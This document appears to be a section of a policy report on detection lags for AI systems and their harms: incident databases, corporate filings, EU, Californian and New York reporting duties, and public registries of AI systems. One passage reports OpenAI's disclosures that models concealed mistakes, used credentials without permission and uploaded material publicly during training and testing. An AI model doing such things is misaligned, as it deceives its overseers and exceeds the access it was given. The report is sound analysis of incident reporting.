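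Outsiders therefore discovered 12% of the systems. To get the discovery rate, the researchers add up the time each system spent in use and undiscovered. If the total is 1,500 years, λ is 60/1,500, or 0.04 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. This calculation avoids right truncation and growth bias because systems that are still hidden count towards the 1,500 years. Retired systems count for as long as they ran, so the calculation can separate discovery from retirement. If some of the 60 were discovered only after retirement, the researchers would have to leave those out of the rate and report them separately.

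The sample would also make capture–recapture usable. A random sample is independent of press coverage, so it doesn't matter how reporters chose their stories. If a list based on press reports contained 240 such systems across the industry, and 12% of those in the sample were on that list, the estimated total would be about 2,000.

The researchers would still need to record who discovered each system, because λ can be much higher for regulators or trade journalists than for the public. They would also need a common definition of a system and a shared identifier for each one, so that they don't count a product with three brand names as three discoveries.

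Getting complete answers could be the hardest part. When California asked warehouse employers for their quotas, only about a third replied. If the insurers with the most to hide are the least likely to answer, the sample will make the discovery rate look too high. Even full cooperation would not reveal shadow AI, which employees use without the company's knowledge.

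## Incident records and reporting deadlines

Even after outsiders know about an AI system, its harms can take months to appear in an incident record. Among recorded incidents with known dates, the median delay is 117 days. New laws require companies to report the most serious incidents within deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days, but the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and most of the delay can come before that.

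### What the 117 days measure

Allmendinger and colleagues found a median delay of 117 days, but the delays varied widely. About a quarter of the incidents entered a database within five days, and another quarter took more than 16 months.

The databases recorded a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of the 9,001 cases, so the delay for the rest is unknown. The missing delays may well be longer than the known ones, because harm from a biased scoring model often has no obvious start date, unlike a crash.

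The dates are also approximate. When a harm was known only to the year, the researchers dated it 1 January, which makes some delays look too long. When a database gave only the month or year of an entry, they generally used the date of the earliest news story from that period that the entry cited. This makes the delay look too short, because it ends when the story was published rather than when the harm entered the database.

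### AI harms in company filings

A company usually learns of a harm before a database volunteer does, so its filings could in principle record it sooner. Companies registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these disclosures covered the harms in the databases.

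The researchers sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, and did the same with the warnings in 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100. For each incident, the researchers looked for a warning about that type of AI risk in the company's latest annual filing from before the harm began and in any quarterly filings since. They then checked the company's next filing. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

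| Did the company mention this type of AI risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the harm | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about that type of risk both before and afterwards, so the incident belongs in the first row. The changes to Google Search that cut traffic to Turkish news outlets that month belong in the last row.

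The first row uses a loose standard that counts even a vague sentence as a match. One match pairs false statements by Microsoft's Bing chatbot with a filing that warned "AI algorithms may be flawed". Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. When they had already mentioned the risk, they usually left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk.

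Companies were especially likely to omit harms that cost them little from their filings. In 98% of cases involving disinformation and other harms to society, the company never mentioned the relevant risk, compared with 33% of cases in which a system failed or someone attacked it. Companies had warned of the risk beforehand in 58% of cases where they supplied the system, but in only 24% where they just used it. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to an investor in such a large company. If so, investors' filings would be a poor source for harms such as a warehouse worker's injury, even if the company were honest.

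The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This seems to be because many companies added general warnings about AI at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and not because disclosure got faster. The share of companies that mentioned any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, and only 6% of the new mentions followed a similar incident at the same company in the previous year.

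A company that omits a warning hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it is required to disclose only material risks. Most of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company. The study excluded OpenAI because it isn't registered, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Press records against crash reports

Researchers can rarely check an incident record based on press reports against a complete one. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and face penalties if they don't. They also report how many miles the cars drive.

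Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage. The two series had almost nothing to do with each other. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. The state received at least one collision report every month and as many as 22, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none at all in 54% of months. (The researchers say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

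They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", as epidemiologists do with outbreaks, once using the database and once using the state's reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation with the collisions when they shifted the database series in time to allow for slow recording. These incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the database. If every report arrived two months late, for example, moving the series back by two months would line it up with the collisions. They tried every shift of up to six months in either direction, and the best one, two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199.

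This test isn't quite conclusive. Real delays range from days to years, so they would spread the series out as well as shift it, and no single shift can correct for that. But the database series appears to date incidents by when they happened, not when they were recorded. If so, delay should hardly affect it. Delay is even less likely to explain the counts. If a month has 22 collisions and the database holds at most four incidents, the rest are missing and probably won't be added later.

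Press coverage also does not always track the number of collisions. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company suspended its service. The state's reports then showed almost no Cruise collisions. But the database showed more driverless-car incidents in the months after the suspension than before, which the researchers attribute to a burst of coverage.

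Some of the mismatch arises because the database series includes incidents in other states and incidents involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge, neither of which belongs in California's reports on driverless testing. Excluding them might have produced a somewhat better match.

Abraham and colleagues think people can still learn a lot by reading incident reports instead of counting them. Using the database alone, they identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the moments when the risk on the state's roads changed. Incident reports can therefore show where AI has been deployed as well as what harm it has caused. However, the researchers already knew the history, so this was an easy test.

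### Why deepfakes reach the record in a day

Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for incidents since 2021 involving deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. The curve they fitted to the driverless-car delays implies a median of about 17 days. The 170 days for driverless cars is a mean, so it isn't comparable with the deepfake median.

Many deepfakes are public from the start. A fake video of a politician has to reach an audience to do any damage, and some of that audience will be journalists. A reporter may also not know when a scam began and give only the date it came to light. The recorded delay is then close to zero, however long the true delay was.

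The one-day median also leaves out every deepfake that nobody recognised. If a fake voice on the phone persuades a clerk to transfer money and the company absorbs the loss without reporting it, the incident will never enter a database, so its delay will not be counted.

### Correcting for late records

Because records arrive late, the most recent months in an incident database always look quieter than they were. The usual correction is to divide the number of incidents recorded so far by the share that a database would normally have recorded by now:

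estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this age

Half of the dated incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection had entered a database within 117 days of beginning. If a database holds 40 incidents that began 117 days ago, about 80 will therefore reach it eventually. The same estimate can be made at 5 days, when a quarter had entered, and at 485 days, when three quarters had. The counts below are invented.

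| Incidents began | Share normally recorded by now | Recorded so far | Estimated total | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485 days ago | 75% | 60 | 80 | 70–90 |
| 117 days ago | 50% | 40 | 80 | 62–98 |
| 5 days ago | 25% | 20 | 80 | 50–110 |

The raw counts fall from 60 to 20 even though nothing has improved, while the corrected counts stay level. The correction is least certain for the newest incidents, which a regulator would most like to know about. The ranges in the table also assume that the shares are exact.

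The shares in the table are probably too high, and the totals estimated from them too low. The collection ends in early September 2026, so it misses incidents reported later, and this right truncation makes its delays look too short. A single set of shares also can't suit every kind of harm. Deepfakes are mostly reported within about a day, so the table would double a deepfake count from 117 days ago that was already nearly complete.

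Abraham and colleagues estimated separate delays for driverless cars and deepfakes, and corrected only the last six months of records for driverless cars and the last four for deepfakes. Before estimating the delays, they discarded records with a delay of more than five years or a report dated before the incident, which together made up 8 to 13% of the records. Removing very long delays keeps typing errors from distorting the curve, but it also removes the cases that stayed secret longest. If one of Rite Aid's false matches from 2013 had entered a database after the 2020 investigation, the five-year limit would have excluded it.

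No version of the correction can add incidents that nobody ever records. The delay shares come only from incidents that reached a database, so by design they rise to 100% for old incidents. In the example, dividing by these shares raises the count from 40 to 80. If one harm in ten gets through the six filters between a harm and a public record, those 80 incidents represent 800. Reaching that figure requires a separate estimate of how much goes unrecorded, using data such as the miles and collision reports that exist for driverless cars in California.

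### The European duty and its postponement

Several governments now require some companies to report incidents directly. The EU AI Act imposes the widest duty. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to report any serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws.

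The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause without first telling the authority. The authority has 7 days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately, but no one is required to tell the public.

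The EU meant these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, it published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postpones most of the requirements for high-risk systems. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

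The delay affects incident reporting indirectly. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's start dates, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems but not the chapter containing Article 73, which sets the reporting duty. That duty has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it seems to cover no systems yet because the definition of a high-risk system is not in force. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules when lawmakers agreed the delay, and a company that has reported nothing since August would presumably take the same view.

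Much of the reporting system was not ready. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the changes in 2026, and several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that would receive the reports.

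Since August 2025, providers of the general-purpose models that pose the largest risks have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires them to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office will also receive the Article 73 reports for the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, and AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

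### American deadlines and late crash reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Separate provisions cover the models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for large developers starting in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the reports to be published.

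US crash-reporting rules cover both advanced driver assistance and automated driving. They date from 2021, so there has been more time for violations. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies must report the most serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five days of receiving notice. They must report less serious crashes involving automated driving once a month. NHTSA publishes the data, although companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential.

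| Duty | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Provider | Provider or deployer becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or AI Office; Commission |
| EU AI Act, riskiest general-purpose models | Provider | No fixed event | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
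| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A New York state office |
| US crash reporting | Vehicle makers and operators | Company receives notice of the crash | 5 days for the most serious crashes | NHTSA; the public, with some details removed |

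In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it. Outsiders can identify late reports in this case because each one gives the date of the crash and the date of filing, but they can't do this when an authority doesn't publish its reports.

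A report can also be prompt but misleading, so measuring only the reporting delay can miss failures to inform regulators. Cruise filed on time after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

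### When a company becomes aware

Every deadline in the table, except the one for general-purpose models, starts when a company learns of something. A hypothetical case shows how little of the delay these deadlines cover. In 2028, when the EU's rules for hiring software should apply, a hotel chain buys a tool that screens job applications. The tool marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, including gaps caused by illness, and so discriminates against disabled people.

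| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tool wrongly rejects its first applicant |
| 240 | A rejected applicant complains, and the chain's staff file it as an ordinary complaint |
| 400 | A charity sends the chain 30 similar cases, and its lawyers recognise a serious incident |
| 405 | The chain tells the provider |
| 415 | The provider reports to the national authority, on the last permitted day |
| 640 | A newspaper tells the story, and an incident database adds it |

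The authority learns of the harm after 415 days, and the legal deadline covers only the last 15. If the EU replaced its 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one, the authority would learn of the harm on day 403, about 3% sooner, and the provider would have to act before it heard of the harm through the chain.

A dispute over the meaning of "aware" could matter far more. If the chain became aware when someone there read the applicant's complaint on day 240, the report was due by day 255 and arrived 160 days late. The chain would reply that one unhappy applicant is not a serious incident, and that companies reject people for good reasons every day. Both positions are reasonable, which makes the lack of guidance a bigger problem than it might seem.

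Earlier detection would help most. If the chain had compared rejection rates every month and noticed the pattern on day 60, the same 15-day deadline would have made the report due by day 75. But a deadline that starts at awareness gives companies a reason not to look closely for problems. A company that never tests its model for discrimination may never learn of anything it has to report. Massachusetts alleged that the lender Earnest never did such testing.

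The EU AI Act tries to deal with this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The real delay will probably depend more on whether that guidance includes regular checks of results such as the hotel chain's rejection rates than on whether the reporting deadline is 15 days or three.

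The public waits longest. In the example, the newspaper story comes 225 days after the authority received the report, and the provider's filing has no effect on the story's date. These rules could therefore greatly improve what regulators know without changing the median delay in the public databases.

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

California's collision reports are the best evidence for mandatory reporting. They showed at least one collision every month, while the press-based database had none in more than half of the months. Combined with mileage reports, they also let researchers calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles, and the number of incidents in the database stayed about level while the rate appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it doesn't show that the cars became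 safer.

Much of this success comes from the kind of event being reported. A collision is easy to identify, a car's sensors record it, and the few companies involved need the state's permission to test. By contrast, a duty to report "serious incidents" leaves the company to decide whether a run of odd rejections counts. Mengesha and colleagues also complain that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that would commonly be considered serious. Similar rules for hiring or pricing software would therefore produce a much less complete record than California's.

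Voluntary reports can cover incidents that no law defines. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and came with six reports. In some of these cases, models had concealed mistakes, used credentials without permission or uploaded material to the public internet, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). They did so during training and testing, so most or all of the six would probably fall outside the state laws' definitions, which focus on catastrophic harm.

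OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as too ad hoc and said its new process should make incidents public sooner, even before it has finished investigating them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company is also introducing a new way to report safety issues internally. This may matter more than the public disclosures, because a company can't disclose incidents that its staff don't report.

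OpenAI said it had observed the six behaviours in the previous six months. If so, the public learned of them within about 184 days. The International Business Times dated them to the past year, which would double the maximum delay. Either way, the delay is in the same range as for driverless cars, but outsiders could not have found these incidents themselves because they happened inside the company.

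The scheme's weakness is that OpenAI chooses what to publish. Outsiders cannot tell whether the six reports cover all the serious cases or only a small part of them. If the next batch contains twelve, they will not know whether the models got worse or the reporting got better. The scheme may also be less than fully voluntary, despite its name. The FTC had begun investigating OpenAI over the summer, though there is no evidence that this prompted the announcement.

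Governments can encourage more of these disclosures. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they report near misses. They also propose reporting deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity. But nobody could use voluntary reports to estimate how often problems happen, which is also true of NASA's aviation scheme.

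The best arrangement is probably to require companies to report a short list of clearly defined events, along with how much they use the system, and to provide a protected voluntary channel for everything else. The required reports should also be public where possible. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The EU's reports are confidential, so they don't put that kind of pressure on companies. Companies may be more candid in confidential reports, but no one can test that until they start filing them.

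Another problem with relying on voluntary disclosure is that a developer that publishes six incidents looks worse than a competitor that has had sixty but published none.

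## Registries of AI systems in use

Incident reports reach an authority only after an AI system has done harm. Outsiders could learn of a system earlier from a registry, an official list of AI systems in use. If every organisation filed an entry before switching a system on, and anyone could read it, the detection lag would be zero. But most existing registries cover only government bodies, and Dutch auditors found that their country's register listed only 5% of the systems that government organisations reported using.

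### What a registry needs to record

To shorten the detection lag, a registry needs entries from deployers, who know when they started using a system on real customers. Suppose only the supplier of the hypothetical home insurer's software had to register it. The public would learn that claim-flagging software was on sale, but not that this insurer used it.

If the insurer had to file a public entry before its pilot on 4 March 2024, the public's lag would be zero instead of 442 days. A yearly list would help much less. If the regulator published one on 31 January 2025, the public would learn of the software on day 333, 109 days before the newspaper story. The regulator would gain only ten days, because the former employee's tip came on day 343.

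The most important field is the start date, because without it someone who finds a new entry can't tell whether the system began last month or five years ago. The form also has to specify whether a pilot counts as the start. An end date is useful because companies retire some systems before anyone asks about them. The number of people affected gives a rough measure of exposure. OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a review of public registers, sorts the information they publish by stage of a system's life. A register can describe a system's design in detail and still omit when its use began.

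Somebody also has to look for missing entries, because the registry doesn't show whether a company with no entry uses no AI or failed to file.

### The arithmetic of delay and coverage

Suppose an inventory covers all systems begun in a calendar year and comes out one month after the year ends. If systems start evenly through the year, the average delay is 7 months, which is half the 12-month interval plus the month needed to publish. The delay for the British financial survey is calculated the same way.

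Systems that nobody registers take longer to come to light. If c is the share of systems registered, R is their average delay and U is the average delay for the rest, then:

average lag = c × R + (1 − c) × U

If the delay is 7 months for the 30% of systems that are registered and 48 months for the rest, the average delay is about 36 months (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 48 = 35.7).

| How often the list comes out | Share registered | Average delay of registered systems | Overall average lag |
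|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | 48 months |
| Yearly, one month after year-end | 30% | 7 months | 35.7 months |
| Monthly, on the last day | 30% | 0.5 months | 33.8 months |
| Yearly, one month after year-end | 60% | 7 months | 23.4 months |
| Yearly, one month after year-end | 90% | 7 months | 11.1 months |

Publishing monthly instead of yearly shortens the delay by about two months, while doubling the share of systems registered shortens it by about a year. A government with a limited budget should therefore pay to find unregistered systems before paying for faster publication.

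Even the drop from 48 months to 36 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the registered systems would otherwise have stayed hidden as long as unregistered ones. Companies are probably more willing to register systems they don't mind people knowing about. If the registered 30% would have come to light within 12 months anyway, the average delay without a registry would be 37.2 months, and the registry would shorten it by only a month and a half.

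### Five official registries

| Registry | Who files | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Once a year | Everyone |
| UK transparency records | Government departments and some other public bodies | From the pilot phase | Everyone, though departments can withhold some fields |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government organisations | No general deadline in law | Everyone |
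| Chinese algorithm filings | Companies whose online services could influence public opinion | Within ten working days of launch | The regulator; the public gets a summary |
| EU database (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Before sale or use | Everyone, except for police and migration systems |

Only the Chinese filings and the EU database cover private companies, and the EU will not require private deployers to register. Few if any of the systems in the retail, logistics and finance cases would have appeared in an American or British registry.

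### The US inventory

Federal agencies must report their uses of AI under several laws and orders, including the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Most of the others are still in development. If an agency later uses one of these, the public will already know about it, so the detection lag will be zero.

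The inventory came out later than planned. Under internal guidance obtained by FedScoop, agencies were to submit their lists by 4 November 2025 and post them by 2 December, but the first deadline fell during a government shutdown. Official posting began on 28 January 2026, though a few agencies had posted their lists earlier that month, and OMB published the combined list on 14 April. For uses that began evenly through 2025, the average delay was about seven months on the agencies' own websites and more than nine in the combined list.

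The doubling in a year doesn't mean that the government's use of AI doubled. NASA alone went from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase. When FedScoop asked whether the growth came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said, "It's probably both and also NASA." More agencies are also taking part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 in 2023, none of them small, and 41 in 2025, including 11 small ones. (OMB evidently counted differently to get its figure of 56.) A fixed group of agencies gives a fairer comparison. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, followed 11 agencies, whose reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Better reporting could still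 explain part of that increase.

The list has two large gaps. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies don't have to list common commercial products individually. OMB considers individual entries for these products "impracticable", so agencies only certify each year that they have such uses. A reader can therefore learn that an agency uses off-the-shelf AI, but not which office began using a chatbot or when.

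Reporters have still learned a lot from the inventory. The Department of Homeland Security's list, published on 28 January, includes more than 200 uses in operation or development, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common purpose. FedScoop notes that the data analysis company Palantir appeared in the list for the first time, although people had long assumed it supplied the department. One of its tools, ELITE, uses generative AI to pull information from criminal records and warrants for officers who carry out deportations.

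The technology site 404 Media had described ELITE about two weeks earlier, but WIRED learned of another Palantir tool from the inventory itself. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses that tool to sort and summarise tips from the public. The detection lag could be calculated only because the tool's entry included a start date, May 2025. The lag was eight to nine months, close to what would be expected for a yearly list.

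Agencies decide for themselves how to describe their systems, and uses they label "high-impact" must meet minimum standards for managing risk. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security later removed that label from a few uses, including a mobile identity tool for travellers, for which it gave no reason. Because the whole list is published as a file, anyone who had saved the January version could spot the difference, but no outside body had to approve the change.

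New York State's comptroller, its chief auditor, found in 2025 that there was "no inventory of what AI the state is using" (Government Technology). A follow-up audit of New York City in August 2026 found that the city relied on its agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools.

### The British and Dutch registers

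Britain had published 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and 125 by the time OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* described the scheme. The government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025. A tool that came into use in April 2025 could be missing without affecting the target, which also excluded the departments' associated public bodies. No outside auditor appears to have checked how many tools the departments failed to identify.

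The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used, then compared the answers with the public Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The organisations named 433 systems. About 22 of them, or 5%, were in the register.

Some of the missing systems did not need to be registered. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that registration is not required for all AI systems, and the organisations described 167 of the 433 as experimental. But even if every registered system was among the 266 that were not experimental, only about 8% of those would be registered. The true figure is probably lower, because an organisation that forgot to register a system may also have forgotten to mention it to the auditors.

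The 5% can't be the share of high-risk systems that are in the register, although members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, read it that way. The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk, so one registered system would be 3.3% and two would be 6.7%.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) warns in its full Dutch report that organisations have a reason to avoid the high-risk label, because it brings the strict requirements of the EU AI Act. If a registry is compulsory only for high-risk systems, an organisation that understates a system's risk also avoids having to register it.

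The lower house of the Dutch parliament asked for a plan from each ministry to register algorithms that greatly affect people, in addition to the plans for high-risk AI. In July 2025, the prime minister's ministry had one algorithm in the register, according to Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025). Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) reports that the cabinet admitted the following month that progress was still insufficient.

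### Registries that reach companies

China has required algorithm filings since March 2022. A company whose recommendation or ranking service could influence public opinion must file within ten working days of launching it. The company gives the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, a description of the algorithm and its own assessment of the risks. The regulator then publishes batches of short entries that name the company and explain roughly what each algorithm does. The first batch, in August 2022, had 30 entries and included software that assigns orders to food couriers. Generative AI services go through a separate procedure, which 302 had completed by the end of 2024.

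If companies comply, the regulator learns about these services within about two weeks of deployment, much sooner than in any of the American or European cases. The public has to wait for the next batch and never sees the risk assessment. The rules also focus on online services with a public audience, so they may not cover software that companies use internally to score warehouse workers or flag insurance claims.

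Providers of high-risk systems will have to register them in the EU database before selling them, and public bodies will have to register before using them. A job applicant will be able to see that a screening tool is on sale in her country but not which private employers use it. The hypothetical home insurer's software would not appear, because the Act's high-risk list covers life and health insurance but not home insurance. The form has no field for the date of first use. This matters less for public bodies, because they cannot lawfully start using a system before the filing date.

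Because the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, the database will contain little before December 2027. The European Commission had also wanted to drop the registration requirement for providers whose systems fall within a high-risk area but who judge them harmless. Lawmakers kept it. The requirement partly addresses the Dutch auditors' worry, because a provider that opts out of the strict rules must do so publicly.

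### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of whether private employers disclose their use of AI when legally required to, although it does not create a registry. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results on their websites and notify applicants.

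In October and November 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to applicants as part of the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each site, about as long as a keen applicant might. The study found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them, and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had both.

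Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, this means the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a company gives a program's score for an applicant 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. It doesn't apply if another company uses the same program but gives the score 30%, one interview 40% and the other 30%. Outsiders can't see these weights, and each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

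Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The compliance rate was 5% if all 267 used a covered tool and 100% if only those 14 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody can tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

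The published audits were suspiciously good. Each reported impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators start to suspect discrimination below that level. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

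An employer with a bad result has a good financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the employer expects a one-in-50 chance of being caught each year, the expected fine is about $11,000 a year. Publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

The actual chance of being caught seems to have been even lower at first. The city acts on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published. In December 2025 the state comptroller released an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance.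 State auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Officials had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

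Employers have published more audits since the students' search. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 from the law's first 16 months. They had to search for the audits because the city keeps no central list.

### New York State's layoff notices

Employers planning large layoffs in New York State must file a notice with the state's labour department. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to National Law Review (2026).

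After nearly a year, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. No employer blamed AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported that no employer had blamed AI in a notice.

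Few employers may have had anything to disclose. A New York Fed survey of businesses in the region in August 2025 found that very few had laid people off because of AI. They were more likely to retrain staff or hire fewer people, and neither requires a layoff notice. If 1% of the 162 employers had cut jobs because of AI and all answered honestly, the chance of seeing no ticks would still be about one in five. At 5%, it would be about one in 4,000.

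Companies elsewhere do voluntarily attribute job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 54,694 such cuts in the US by this point in 2025 and 142,393 so far in 2026, or 21% of this year's total, Giella reports. Some companies may exaggerate AI's role because investors like to hear it. Still, if AI caused anything like that share of New York's layoffs, some employers probably filled in the form incorrectly. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the checkbox existed.

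To answer the question, an employer must also judge what caused the dismissals. A company that introduces a chatbot, loses a big client and then dismisses 40 call-centre workers can truthfully say that it lost the client. An inspector could check whether the company used a chatbot, but would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the dismissals. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

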